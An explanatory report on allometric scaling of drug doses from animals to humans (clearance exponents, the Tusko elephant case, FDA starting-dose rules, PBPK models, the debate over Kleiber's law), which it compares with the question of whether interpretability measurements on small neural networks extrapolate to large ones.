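# Allometric scaling of drug doses, and whether the internal mechanisms of neural networks scale as predictably

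## What is an allometric law, and what could be its counterpart in a neural network?

Allometric scaling means predicting a biological quantity in one species from its values in species of other sizes. Pharmacologists use it mainly before a new drug is first given to people. They measure how fast a few animal species clear the drug from their blood, fit a line to those measurements against body weight, and extend the line to a 70 kg person. The resulting estimate is often good enough to start from, but occasionally it is badly wrong. Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of neural networks face a similar problem, because they take many of their measurements on small models and want to know what holds in large ones. This comparison is the report's own analogy, not an established line of research.

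### The power law

An allometric law is a power law, Y = a × W^b, where W is body weight and Y is the quantity of interest. The constant a is the value of Y for an animal that weighs 1 kg, and the exponent b describes how Y changes with weight. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log Y = log a + b × log W. If we plot log Y against log W, animals that obey the law therefore lie on a straight line with slope b, which ordinary linear regression can estimate.

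Log-log plots make data look somewhat closer to the fitted line than they are. On a plot that runs from a 20 g mouse to a 3-tonne elephant with a slope of 0.75, a species that misses the line by a factor of two sits only about 8% of the plot's height away from it. A twofold difference in a drug dose can matter much more than that gap suggests.

With an exponent of 1, Y is proportional to weight, so doubling the weight doubles Y and the amount per kilogram stays the same. With an exponent below 1, Y grows more slowly than weight (it is sublinear), so a large animal has less of it per kilogram than a small one. Two sublinear exponents are especially common. One is 0.67, or roughly two-thirds, which is the exponent of surface area. An animal twice as long in every direction has four times the skin and eight times the weight, and 8 to the power two-thirds is 4. The other is 0.75, which the physiologist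 Max Kleiber derived from the resting metabolism of mammals in the 1930s. Neither is universally accepted, and *Pharmacokinetic–Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Pediatric Drug Development* reports that researchers have generally suggested values between 0.63 and 0.78.

Suppose that one animal weighs 100 times as much as another and that clearance, the body's capacity to remove a drug, scales with body weight to the power of 0.75. Since 100^0.75 is about 32, the heavier animal clears about 32 times as much drug at the same blood concentration, or about a third as much per kilogram. With an exponent of 0.67, the factor would be about 22. The gap between the two predictions grows with the difference in weight. A 70 kg human weighs 3,500 times as much as a 20 g mouse, so an exponent of 0.75 multiplies clearance by about 455 and an exponent of 0.67 by about 237.

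### Clearance, volume and half-life

Clearance is the volume of blood or plasma freed of a drug per unit time, measured in units such as litres per hour. If the blood carries 2 mg of the drug per litre and clearance is 5 litres per hour, the body removes 10 mg an hour. Under steady dosing, the concentration settles where removal matches intake, so the average concentration equals the dose rate divided by clearance. An animal with 32 times the clearance therefore needs 32 times the daily dose to hold the same average concentration, which is why clearance is the quantity pharmacologists most want to predict.

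The volume of distribution is the amount of drug in the body divided by its concentration in the blood. It is the volume the drug would fill if it were as concentrated everywhere as it is in blood, and it can exceed the size of the body for a drug that soaks into fat or muscle. In *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of allometric scaling in drug development, Mallillin, Silva and colleagues (2026) put the exponent for this volume near 1, because body water and tissue mass grow roughly in proportion to weight. They put the exponent for clearance near 0.75, but treat that number as a convenient default rather than a constant of nature.

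Half-life, the time in which the concentration falls by half, follows from the other two quantities:

half-life = ln 2 × volume of distribution / clearance

Half-life is proportional to volume divided by clearance, and dividing powers of W subtracts their exponents, so half-life should scale with an exponent of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. In the animal 100 times heavier, volume is 100 times larger and clearance about 32 times larger, so the half-life is about three times as long. Modellers use these exponents routinely. For example, *Translational modeling-based evidence for enhanced efficacy of standard-of-care drugs* scales a cancer-treatment model from mice to humans with exponents of 0.75 for clearance, 1 for volume and −0.25 for rate constants, which are inversely proportional to half-life.

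The exponents for real drugs vary around these figures. *Modelling concentrations of antimicrobial drugs* reports exponents for five cephalosporin antibiotics that range from 0.83 to 1.24 for clearance and from 0.80 to 1.31 for volume. For four of the five drugs, the line accounted for more than 95% of the variation in clearance (an R² above 0.95). Half-lives taken from the literature fitted far worse, with R² between 0.067 and 0.655. This is roughly what we would expect from the subtraction, because when clearance and volume grow at nearly the same rate, their ratio hardly depends on weight, and most of the remaining variation comes from the peculiarities of each species and measurement error.

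### The case of Tusko

The standard cautionary tale about scaling doses in proportion to weight is the death of Tusko, a male Asian elephant in Oklahoma City. In August 1962 two psychiatrists, Louis Jolyon West and Chester Pierce, and a zoo veterinarian, Warren Thomas, injected him with LSD to learn whether it would bring on musth, a recurring aggressive state in male elephants that they called "a form of madness" in *Lysergic acid diethylamide* (1962). They chose 0.1 mg per kilogram, which came to 297 mg for an animal of just under 3 tonnes. According to Whitfield's *In the Beat of a Heart* (2006), the dose looked cautious to them because cats and macaques need at least ten times as much LSD per kilogram as humans do for a similar effect. Tusko collapsed within five minutes, went into continuous seizures, and died an hour and 40 minutes after the injection.

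The physiologist Knut Schmidt-Nielsen later turned the episode into an exercise, which Healthcare Economist's *How much LSD should you give an elephant?* (2020) quotes. He started with a 2.6 kg cat given 0.1 mg per kilogram, or 0.26 mg in all. Tusko weighed about 1,140 times as much as the cat, so scaling the dose in proportion to weight gives the 297 mg he received. With an exponent of 0.75, the multiplier drops to about 197 and the dose to 51 mg, roughly a sixth of what Tusko received. Schmidt-Nielsen based his own answer on metabolic rate and got 80 mg, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.81.

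| Starting point | Scaled by | Dose for Tusko |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, 0.26 mg | Body weight (exponent 1) | 297 mg |
| Cat, 0.26 mg | Metabolic rate, Schmidt-Nielsen's figure | 80 mg |
| Cat, 0.26 mg | Exponent 0.75 | 51 mg |
| Cat, 0.26 mg | Exponent 0.67 | 29 mg |
| Human, 0.2 mg | Body weight, Schmidt-Nielsen's figure | 8 mg |
| Human, 0.2 mg | Metabolic rate, Schmidt-Nielsen's figure | 3 mg |
| Human, 0.2 mg | Brain size, Schmidt-Nielsen's figure | 0.4 mg |

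Replacing proportional scaling with an exponent of 0.75 lowers the cat-based dose about sixfold. Starting from a human instead of a cat, with the exponent held at 0.75, lowers it a further fifteenfold. The choice of reference species mattered more than the choice of exponent because species differ in how strongly they react to LSD as well as in how fast they remove it. Lethal doses also vary irregularly between species. *Hofmann vs. Paracelsus* (Henríquez-Hernández, Rojas-Hernández and colleagues, 2023) lists the dose that kills half the animals as 16.5 mg per kilogram in rats and 0.3 in rabbits, a 55-fold difference. If a rabbit weighs ten times as much as a rat, slower clearance would explain less than a twofold difference.

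The timing also doesn't fit the usual moral well. Total exposure to a drug, meaning concentration added up over time, equals dose divided by clearance, so at equal milligrams per kilogram the elephant's exposure would have been nearly six times the cat's. But the concentration soon after an injection depends mainly on volume of distribution, which grows in proportion to weight, so the cat and the elephant should have started at about the same level. Slow clearance does its harm over hours, and Tusko fell in five minutes, so an unusual sensitivity to the drug in elephants seems a better explanation.

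It is also not certain that LSD killed the elephant. Erowid's *LSD Related Death of an Elephant* (2002) collects the objections. Twenty minutes after giving the LSD, the team began injecting 2,800 mg of the tranquilliser promazine, and about an hour later they added an unspecified amount of the barbiturate pentobarbital. Either drug may have contributed to the death. In 1984 the psychologist Ronald Siegel gave two elephants the same amount of LSD per kilogram, and both behaved strangely for some hours but survived. However, Siegel put the drug in their drinking water, and a swallowed dose usually enters the blood more slowly than an injected one, so his result weakens the case against LSD but doesn't rule it out as the cause. Whatever killed the elephant, proportional scaling and three-quarter scaling still differ by a factor of almost six over a thousandfold range of weight.

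### Neural networks and their loss

An artificial neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts them slightly in whatever direction improves the output. Large language models have many billions of parameters. The calculation runs in layers, and much of each layer consists of neurons, simple units that add up weighted inputs and pass on a result that is often zero or close to it. The numbers that a layer passes on for a given input are its activations. Together they define a single point in a space with one dimension for each number.

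Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, or strictly the next token, which may be a fragment of a word. They score it by its loss: the average, over many texts, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. When developers train a series of models of increasing size in the same way and with enough data, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve:

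L = E + A / N^α

N is the number of parameters, E is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of the text, and A and α are fitted constants. Subtracting E from the loss leaves a power law, which is a downward-sloping straight line on log-log axes. If α were 0.1, a model with ten times the parameters would have about a fifth less loss above E. Developers fit such curves to small models to plan expensive training runs, which is much like extending a line from mouse, rat and dog to human.

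The loss measures only a model's output, though. Two models with the same loss may compute their answers differently, and the loss curve doesn't show how either one does it. Anyone who wants to know how a model arrives at its answers, or whether people would object to its methods, has to examine its internal mechanisms.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Its basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a passage being in French or a number being a date. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the activation space. The further the activation point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

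A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use those extra directions, though the features then interfere with one another somewhat. The interference stays low as long as few features are active at once, which seems plausible for language, since features such as French text or a date are absent from most sentences.

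Superposition means that counting neurons does not count features. The main tool for pulling features apart is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each d is a direction and each f says how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises two things, the error in reconstructing x and the use of many non-zero f's, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with a few entries out of thousands or millions. Each entry is a latent, and researchers often read it as a candidate feature. The reading needs some care, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, m, in advance.

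A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. In one simple kind, two attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) work in sequence to continue a repeated phrase. The first adds to each word information about the word before it. The second uses this information to find where the current word appeared earlier and raises the probability of the word that followed it. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching components off and measuring how much worse the network performs the task.

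Three internal quantities could plausibly follow an allometric law, with model size in place of body weight. Feature count is the number of distinct features a model represents. An exponent of 1 would mean that the number of features per parameter stays constant, and an exponent below 1 would mean that it falls as models grow, as clearance per kilogram falls with body weight. Sparsity can be measured as the fraction of neurons or latents active on a typical input, which might shrink as models grow. Circuit size is the number of components needed for a fixed task. An exponent of 0 would be the most welcome finding for circuit size, because a larger model would then need no more components than a small one to do the same task.

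Interpretability research mostly studies small models, partly for practical reasons. Ablating components one by one takes longer in larger models, autoencoders for large models are expensive to train, and outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of the largest commercial models. Suppose someone measured one of these quantities in models of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and the three points fell on a line. Could they extend the line to predict the value for a model a hundred times larger, and how large might the error be?

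## How is a human dose worked out from animal data?

For drugs, pharmacologists usually fit the line to data from three or four animal species, use it to predict human clearance, and calculate a dose from that prediction. For the first dose in a volunteer, regulators use a shorter calculation that starts from toxicity tests and doesn't require measuring clearance.

### Fitting the line

Researchers inject a known dose into a vein, take blood samples over the following hours, and plot the drug's concentration against time. Clearance is the dose divided by the area under that curve. If 10 mg injected into a dog produces an area of 4.17 mg·h per litre, the dog's clearance is 2.4 litres per hour, or 40 mL/min. The drug has to go into a vein because often only part of a swallowed dose reaches the blood, and dividing the full dose by the area would then overstate clearance.

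In *ADME, Pharmacokinetic Scaling, Pharmacodynamic and Prediction of Human Dose and Regimen*, Chaira, Subramani and Barman (2023) ask for data from at least three species. Before plotting, they multiply clearance per kilogram by body weight, because the regression uses the clearance of the whole animal. They also divide by the drug's blood-to-plasma concentration ratio to convert plasma clearance into blood clearance.

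The review by Mallillin and colleagues gives an example using a hypothetical drug with data from four species. The last column below shows the clearance on the fitted line at each weight.

| Species | Weight (kg) | Measured clearance (mL/min) | Clearance on the line (mL/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.025 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Rat | 0.25 | 6.25 | 3.7 |
| Monkey | 5 | 15 | 22 |
| Dog | 10 | 40 | 34 |
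| Human | 70 | unknown | 110 |

Least-squares regression picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical misses as small as possible. Because it works on logarithms, a twofold miss counts as much for the mouse as for the dog. For these four animals it gives

log₁₀ CL = 0.603 × log₁₀ BW + 0.931,

where CL is clearance and BW is body weight. The logarithm of 70 is 1.845, so the predicted log clearance is 0.603 × 1.845 + 0.931 = 2.043, and 10^2.043 is about 110 mL/min. Some pharmacologists would apply a correction factor if the exponent were higher, but 0.603 falls in the range where their usual rule leaves the estimate alone.

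Clearance times the target concentration gives the dose rate. A clearance of 110 mL/min is about 158 litres a day, so keeping the average concentration at 1 mg per litre takes about 158 mg a day. If only half of a swallowed dose reaches the blood, the patient needs about 320 mg a day by mouth.

The target concentration comes from separate experiments. For an antiviral drug, it might be a multiple of the concentration that suppresses 90% of viral activity in a laboratory culture. Proteins in the blood bind part of most drugs, and generally only the unbound part can act, so researchers have to allow for binding. If the target is 0.05 mg per litre of unbound drug and proteins bind 95% of the total, the total concentration has to be 1 mg per litre.

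An average concentration doesn't show peaks and troughs, which matter for safety and for how often a patient takes the drug. The Wajima method is one way to predict the whole concentration curve. Researchers rescale each animal's data by dividing time by the drug's mean residence time in the body (volume of distribution over clearance) and concentration by dose over volume. They then reverse the rescaling with the predicted human clearance and volume to get a human curve. In a second hypothetical example from Mallillin and colleagues, residence time runs from 17 minutes in the mouse to 39 minutes in the dog, yet the rescaled curves nearly coincide. The method assumes that the curve has the same shape in every species, which can fail when a drug saturates the enzymes that break it down.

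### Why a good fit says so little about humans

The line in the four-species example fits well, with an R² of 0.939, but Mallillin and colleagues report a 95% prediction interval for human clearance of roughly 6 to 1,970 mL/min. For the target of 1 mg per litre, the daily dose could be anything from 9 mg to 2.8 g. The standard formula, applied to the same four animals, gives an even wider interval of about 4 to 2,900 mL/min.

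R² is high mainly because the animals differ so much in size. It compares the line's errors with the total spread of the data, and clearance here varies 57-fold over a 400-fold range of weight, so almost any rising line would account for most of the spread. The errors are not especially small, since the rat's clearance is 1.7 times the predicted value and the monkey's is only two-thirds of it.

The width of the prediction interval depends on those misses, on the number of species, and on how far the human lies from them. On the log scale, the interval extends above and below the estimate by

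t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²).

Here s is the typical miss, n is the number of species, x₀ is the log weight of the human, and x̄ is the average log weight of the animals. The multiplier t allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate. The calculation for the example goes as follows:

- The typical miss, s, is 0.226 log units, or a factor of about 1.7.
- Four points minus two fitted constants leave two degrees of freedom for estimating s, so t is 4.30. With a very large sample it would be 1.96.
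- Under the square root, the 1 stands for the human's own deviation from the line. The 1/4 stands for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term, 0.89, for uncertainty about its slope. The slope term is large because the human lies 1.97 log units from the animals' average, while even the dog lies only 1.13 away.
- The root is therefore 1.46, and the product is 1.42 log units, or a factor of about 26 in each direction.

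The small number of species widens the interval more than the extrapolation does. Even for an animal in the middle of the weight range, the interval would extend by a factor of 12 each way. If researchers knew that the scatter was exactly 0.226, t would drop to 1.96 and the interval for humans would shrink to about 25 to 490 mL/min.

The exponent is just as uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 1.07, so these data are consistent with 0.67, 0.75 or simple proportionality (an exponent of 1).

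The same formula applies to three neural networks with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. Three points leave one degree of freedom, and t rises to 12.7. Even if the typical miss were only 5%, the prediction interval for a model with 1 trillion parameters would run from about a quarter of the predicted value to about four times it.

Some animals also affect the result much more than others. In this example, doubling the dog's measured clearance would raise the human estimate by about 70%, while doubling the rat's would raise it by 2%. Doubling the mouse's would lower the estimate by a quarter, because raising the line at the light end makes it less steep. Mallillin and colleagues advise refitting the line with each species left out in turn, which is a good way to catch a prediction that depends too heavily on one animal. They also warn that an unusually high clearance in rats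 steepens the slope and inflates the human estimate. In a panel like this one, it would make the slope shallower, because the rat is lighter than average.

The interval also assumes that humans scatter around the line in the same way as the animals. If the human body eliminates the drug by a different route, the true value can fall outside even a very wide interval. But the calculation uses only four points and leaves out what pharmacologists know from other drugs, including that exponents as low as 0.14 are rare. In practice, the method predicts much more accurately than an interval of 6 to 1,970 suggests.

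### Scaling from one species

One way to use that outside knowledge is to fix the exponent in advance. A single species is then enough:

human clearance = animal clearance × (human weight / animal weight)^0.75

The monkey in the example weighs 5 kg and clears the drug at 15 mL/min. A human weighs 14 times as much, and 14^0.75 is about 7.2, so the estimated human clearance is 109 mL/min. Scaling with a fixed exponent is useful early in development, when data from only one species may exist. For antibodies, where developers often have only monkey data, the fixed exponent is usually 0.8 to 0.9.

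Fixing the exponent ignores the uncertainty about the slope instead of reducing it, and the estimate then depends entirely on how typical the chosen animal is. The table compares this method with refitting the regression after leaving out one species.

| Species | Human clearance with this species left out (mL/min) | Human clearance from this species alone, exponent 0.75 (mL/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 70 | 269 |
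| Rat | 108 | 428 |
| Monkey | 169 | 109 |
| Dog | 85 | 172 |

The single-species estimates differ by a factor of four. The monkey estimate nearly matches the one from the full regression, but nobody could tell from these data alone that the monkey was the right choice.

A variant for drugs that the liver removes replaces body weight with liver blood flow. It rests on a standard equation for the liver, which Chaira and colleagues give as

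liver clearance = Q × fᵤ × CLᵢₙₜ / (Q + fᵤ × CLᵢₙₜ).

Q is the blood flow through the liver and fᵤ is the unbound fraction of the drug. CLᵢₙₜ is the intrinsic clearance, the rate at which the liver's enzymes could clear unbound drug if blood flow imposed no limit. The result never exceeds Q, however large CLᵢₙₜ becomes, because the liver cannot remove more drug than the blood brings to it.

Researchers therefore express the animal's clearance as a fraction of its liver blood flow and assume the same fraction in humans. Typical textbook flows are 220 mL/min for a 5 kg monkey and 1,450 mL/min for a 70 kg person. The monkey in the example clears 6.8% of its liver blood flow, and the same fraction in a human gives 99 mL/min. The ceiling also rules out some absurd answers, such as the top of the prediction interval above, at least for a drug that only the liver removes. According to Mallillin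 and colleagues, Nagilla and Ward found that scaling this way from rats or monkeys could match multi-species regression for drugs that depend mainly on liver metabolism.

### The regulators' route to a first dose

Regulators in the United States work from *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics*, a non-binding guidance document that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in July 2005. The FDA has not replaced it and still lists that version as final.

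The calculation begins with the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose tested in a species that does not cause a significant increase in adverse effects over untreated controls. The NOAEL depends on which doses the researchers tested, and toxicity studies often space doses a factor of two apart.

The next step converts the NOAEL into a human equivalent dose by assuming that equal doses per square metre of body surface have equal effects. Each species has a factor, kₘ, equal to its weight divided by its surface area. A 150 g rat has a surface of 0.025 m², so its kₘ is 6. A 60 kg human has 1.62 m² and a kₘ of 37. If the NOAEL in rats is 50 mg/kg, the conversion runs:

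1. 50 mg/kg × 6 = 300 mg per square metre.
2. 300 / 37 = 8.1 mg/kg, the human equivalent dose. The guidance offers a shortcut, which is to divide the rat dose by 6.2.
3. 8.1 / 10 = 0.81 mg/kg after the default tenfold safety factor, or about 49 mg for a 60 kg volunteer.

Surface area grows roughly as weight to the power of 0.67, so this procedure contains an allometric law with a fixed exponent. If the total dose scales as W^b, the dose per kilogram scales as W^(b − 1), and FDA derives the general formula

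human equivalent dose = NOAEL × (animal weight / human weight)^(1 − b).

With b = 0.67, the rat dose of 50 mg/kg converts to a human dose of 6.9 mg/kg. This is slightly lower than the 8.1 mg/kg given by the standard factors, which use measured surface areas and round kₘ to a whole number. With b = 0.75 the human dose is 11.2 mg/kg, and with b = 1 it stays at 50 mg/kg.

The FDA chose an exponent of 0.67 even though it acknowledged that 0.75 works better for scaling the highest tolerable doses of cancer drugs. Averaged over typical body weights, an exponent of 0.75 would raise the human equivalent dose by 88% for mouse data, 57% for rat data and 17% for dog data. The agency preferred the lower doses as safer, and it had no data showing that another exponent worked better for NOAELs. Toxicologists were also already used to scaling by surface area. The choice was therefore partly a policy decision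 about caution, and citing it as evidence for how biology scales would be a mistake.

When several species have been tested for toxicity, the default is to use the lowest human equivalent dose. Mallillin and colleagues give an example with NOAELs of 100 mg/kg in mice, 50 in rats, 20 in dogs and 15 in monkeys. These convert to human equivalent doses of 8.1, 8.1, 10.8 and 4.9 mg/kg. The monkey dose is the lowest, so it is used to calculate the starting dose, which is 34 mg for a 70 kg person after the safety factor is applied. Developers can choose another species if they have evidence that it represents humans better.

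The safety factor covers differences between humans and animals in sensitivity to the drug and in how the body handles it, as well as harms that animals cannot report, such as headaches. The FDA describes ten as a historically accepted value, so it was not derived from a statistical analysis of prediction errors. Developers should raise it if the animals suffered irreversible damage, if toxicity rises steeply with dose, or if the drug acts on a target that no earlier drug has tested in people. They may lower it for a new member of a well-understood class. For some drugs that act on the immune system or on new targets, developers also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect and start there if it is lower than the dose calculated with the safety factor.

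The guidance uses a different conversion for some drugs. For example, it scales doses of large proteins injected into the blood in direct proportion to body weight. Scaling an ordinary drug's dose this way would give a human equivalent dose about six times higher than the usual conversion gives from rat data, and about twelve times higher from mouse data.

The FDA says it does not ask for a clearance prediction because most applications lack enough animal data for a sound pharmacokinetic model, and because the model could mislead even with enough data. Humans may absorb or metabolise the drug differently from animals, and the toxic agent may be an unidentified breakdown product instead of the drug that researchers measured. The surface-area method doesn't solve these problems, but it starts from a dose at which researchers saw no significant harm in animals and then divides by ten.

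### Physiological models and laboratory data

The main mechanistic alternative is a physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model. It represents the body as a set of organs connected by blood flow and follows the drug through each of them. For a tissue that does not break the drug down, the basic equation is

V × dC/dt = Q × (C_blood − C/K),

where V is the tissue's volume, Q its blood flow and C the drug concentration in it. K is the ratio of tissue to blood concentration once the two have reached equilibrium. The equation says that the amount in the tissue changes by what the blood carries in minus what it carries out. To move from rat to human, the modeller replaces the rat's organ volumes and blood flows with human ones, so no exponent is necessary for that step.

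The model still needs a value for the drug's clearance, which researchers can estimate in vitro by incubating the drug with human liver cells or enzyme preparations and measuring how quickly it disappears. Scaling that rate up to a whole liver gives the intrinsic clearance. If the liver's blood flow is 1,450 mL/min and fᵤ × CLᵢₙₜ is 120 mL/min, the liver equation gives a clearance of 111 mL/min. Because this estimate comes from human enzymes, it can reveal a species difference that a line fitted to animal data would miss.

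Mallillin and colleagues (2026) recommend allometry as a quick first estimate to check against in vitro results and a PBPK model. If the methods agree within about twofold, they would accept a single best estimate. If not, they advise against averaging, because the disagreement suggests that one of the methods has the wrong elimination route or a bad input. Until researchers find the error, the cautious choice for a first dose is the estimate with the lowest clearance. This seems sensible, though two of the review's authors work for Simulations Plus, which sells PBPK software. Mallillin and colleagues also concede that PBPK models with many adjustable parameters and little data can fit well without predicting well.

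*Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling to Predict Human Pharmacokinetics*, a preprint by Niloy, Horn and colleagues (2026), models the cancer drug mithramycin and a new variant of it, using data from mice, rats and monkeys. Researchers did not fully understand how the body eliminates either drug, so the team had to estimate human clearance separately and feed it into the model. They tried a regression across the three species and scaling from the monkey with a fixed exponent of 0.75. Both methods predicted mithramycin concentrations in patients poorly.

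A third method worked better. The team calculated how much of each animal's clearance kidney filtration could explain, averaged the unexplained share across species, and assumed the same share in humans. Predicted total exposure came within 5% of the observed value, although predicted concentrations at individual times averaged about half the measured ones. The team chose this method because it matched the patient data for mithramycin, so that one match is weak evidence that it will work for the new drug. For the new drug, the two allometric methods predicted about 8 times the exposure of mithramycin at the same dose, and the third method predicted 15 times.

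The model in Niloy and colleagues also illustrates the danger of adjustable parameters. To fit the monkey data for the new drug, they had to set its blood-to-plasma concentration ratio to 0.02. Plasma makes up more than half of blood, so the ratio would be above 0.5 even if no drug entered the blood cells. They consider the low value plausible, but it probably compensates for an error elsewhere in the model. Of the three parameters they varied, this ratio most affected the predictions for humans.

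Regulators are encouraging methods that use fewer animals. In March 2026, FDA issued draft guidance on how developers can validate such methods, and in September FDA (2026) changed its regulations to clarify that developers may use them, where appropriate, in safety testing before human trials. RAPS's *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach* reports on another draft, which covers choosing first human doses with quantitative systems pharmacology, models that simulate a drug's effects as well as its concentration. Companies asked for clearer and more flexible rules. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives*, FDA officials told reporters in March that animal testing would not disappear entirely. Many developers will therefore still have animal data to scale for now.

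## Why would clearance follow a three-quarter power of body weight?

Pharmacologists took the exponent of 0.75 from studies of metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses per unit time. Using it for drugs assumes that metabolic rate scales with the three-quarter power of body weight and that clearance scales with metabolic rate. Biologists have argued about the first assumption for most of a century. The second is probably weaker but gets less attention.

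### Heat loss and surface area

The oldest theory predicts an exponent of two-thirds. Sarrus and Rameaux proposed in 1839 that metabolic rate depends on heat loss and so rises with surface area, and Max Rubner checked the idea on dogs in 1883, according to *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2014). The derivation takes two lines:

1. Surface area grows as W^(2/3), as noted earlier.
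2. A resting animal at a steady temperature makes heat as fast as its surface loses it, so metabolic rate also grows as W^(2/3).

If a 70 kg animal made as much heat per gram as a 20 g mouse, each square centimetre of its skin would have to lose about 15 times as much heat as the mouse's. The derivation assumes that large and small animals have the same shape and lose heat equally fast per unit of skin, but thick fur or long legs would change this. Heat loss also can't fully explain sublinear scaling, because metabolic rate per gram also falls with size in many cold-blooded animals, which don't need to hold a steady temperature.

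### Kleiber's 13 species

Kleiber also expected an exponent of two-thirds, but he found a higher one in 1932 when he compared the basal metabolic rates of 13 kinds of mammal, from 0.15 to 679 kg. (Basal means at rest, without food to digest, and at a comfortable temperature.) Dodds, Rothman and Weitz refitted his data in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (2001) and got 0.738.

Many early compilations gave an exponent of about 0.73. Clarke (2025) writes in *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology* that Kleiber suggested in 1961 rounding this up to 0.75 to make slide-rule calculations easier. A slide-rule user can get W^0.75 by cubing W and taking the square root twice. The resulting formula, 70 × W^0.75 kilocalories a day with W in kilograms, became known as Kleiber's law.

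Later data sets that seemed to confirm the law relied partly on earlier results. Samuel Brody's 1945 compilation listed 67 mammals, but Dodds and colleagues found that 32 of the points were artificial. Brody had calculated most of these from earlier equations and adjusted a few for the animals' activity. The other 35 points give an exponent of 0.72. Axel Hemmingsen's 1960 graph, which biologists often cite as evidence that the law is universal, has 15 points for mammals, mostly from Brody. Hemmingsen drew a line with a slope of 0.73 instead of fitting one to the points, because Kleiber and Brody had already established that value.

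### The branching network

For decades the three-quarter exponent had no accepted explanation. In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed one based on how the body distributes blood. In their model the arteries form a tree. Each vessel splits into n smaller ones, and the tree ends in capillaries, the tiny vessels that pass oxygen to the tissues. The exponent follows in five steps:

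1. Capillaries have the same size in every mammal and carry blood at the same rate. Metabolic rate B is therefore proportional to the number of capillaries, N.
2. The network fills the body. Each vessel serves a region about as wide as the vessel is long, and the regions at any one level together make up the whole body. Cutting a region into n equal parts reduces its width by a factor of n^(1/3), so each branch is shorter than its parent by that factor. From capillary to aorta these factors multiply up to N^(1/3), so the aorta is N^(1/3) times as long as a capillary.
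3. Evolution has minimised the energy that the heart spends on pumping. For blood that moves in pulses, West, Brown and Enquist concluded that the cross-sections of the branches must add up to the cross-section of their parent. The total cross-section is then the same at every level, and it equals N times that of one capillary.
4. The blood volume at each level is the total cross-section times the vessel length. Since this volume shrinks by a constant ratio from one level to the next, the blood in the whole tree is a roughly constant multiple of the blood in the aorta. It therefore grows as N × N^(1/3) = N^(4/3).
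5. Blood makes up the same fraction of every mammal's weight, so W is proportional to N^(4/3). Turning this round, N and B are proportional to W^(3/4).

A larger body needs longer blood vessels to supply each capillary. An animal 16 times as heavy as another has 16 times as much blood, but each capillary takes twice as much blood to supply, so the animal can have only eight times as many capillaries.

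The exponent depends mostly on the third step. Suppose every vessel splits into two. For the branches' combined cross-section to equal their parent's, each must have 71% of the parent's radius, which gives an exponent of 0.75. At 79%, every level would hold the same volume of blood and the exponent would be close to 1. At 75%, it would be 0.86. Small differences in how vessels taper therefore change the exponent substantially, and the case for 71% rests on the claim about pumping energy.

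Dodds and colleagues found that this claim doesn't follow from the mathematics. For steady flow, minimising the energy gives the 79% ratio and an exponent of about 1. For pulsing flow, the equations contradict one another and imply that vessel walls have negative thickness. A reasonable correction gives an exponent of 6/7, or about 0.86. The three-quarter result still holds if we assume that the cross-sections add up, but then the model no longer explains why they should.

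The first step has problems too. Muscle measurements cited by Dodds and colleagues suggest that the number of capillaries grows with an exponent between 0.75 and 1. Not all capillaries are in use at rest, so their number may be more closely related to an animal's maximum metabolic rate, which is thought to scale with an exponent nearer 1. The biologists Jan Kozłowski and Marek Konarzewski argued that the network's capacity can't limit metabolic rate at rest, because the rate rises four- or fivefold during activity.

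Defenders of the model reply that natural selection can minimise the energy used for pumping at rest without ruling out less efficient operation during exercise. They also argue that critics object to details of the vessels that the general argument doesn't need. A simpler network model by Jayanth Banavar and colleagues derives the three-quarter power without any fractal branching, although Dodds and colleagues think it makes inconsistent assumptions about how blood volume scales. In *The origin of allometric scaling laws in biology from genomes to ecosystems*, West and Brown (2005) emphasise the model's breadth, applying the same few constraints to plant vessels, growth and the density of mitochondria, the structures in cells that release energy.

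Some of the exchanges have been bad-tempered. When another critic challenged the mathematics in the *Journal of Experimental Biology*, Enquist said in The Scientist's *Metabolic theory spat heats up* that the critic had miscopied an equation and made a calculus mistake. He may well have been right, but his reply doesn't address Dodds and colleagues' objection, which is to the minimisation itself.

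### What larger data sets show

Dodds and colleagues also tested the exponent itself. They took two-thirds as the null hypothesis and refitted the main collections of mammal data, splitting each at a body weight of 10 kg. The table gives the exponents, with the number of species or data points in brackets.

| Data | Under 10 kg | Over 10 kg | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiber | 0.667 (5) | 0.754 (8) | 0.738 (13) |
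| Brody, without the artificial points | 0.709 (26) | 0.760 (9) | 0.718 (35) |
| Heusner | 0.668 (357) | 0.877 (34) | 0.710 (391) |

The slope is steeper among large mammals in all three collections. Kleiber's high exponent seems to be due in large part to his choice of animals, since eight of his 13 weighed over 10 kg, compared with 34 of the 391 in Alfred Heusner's collection. For 398 species of birds, almost all of them light, the exponent is 0.664, and the data clearly rule out 0.75.

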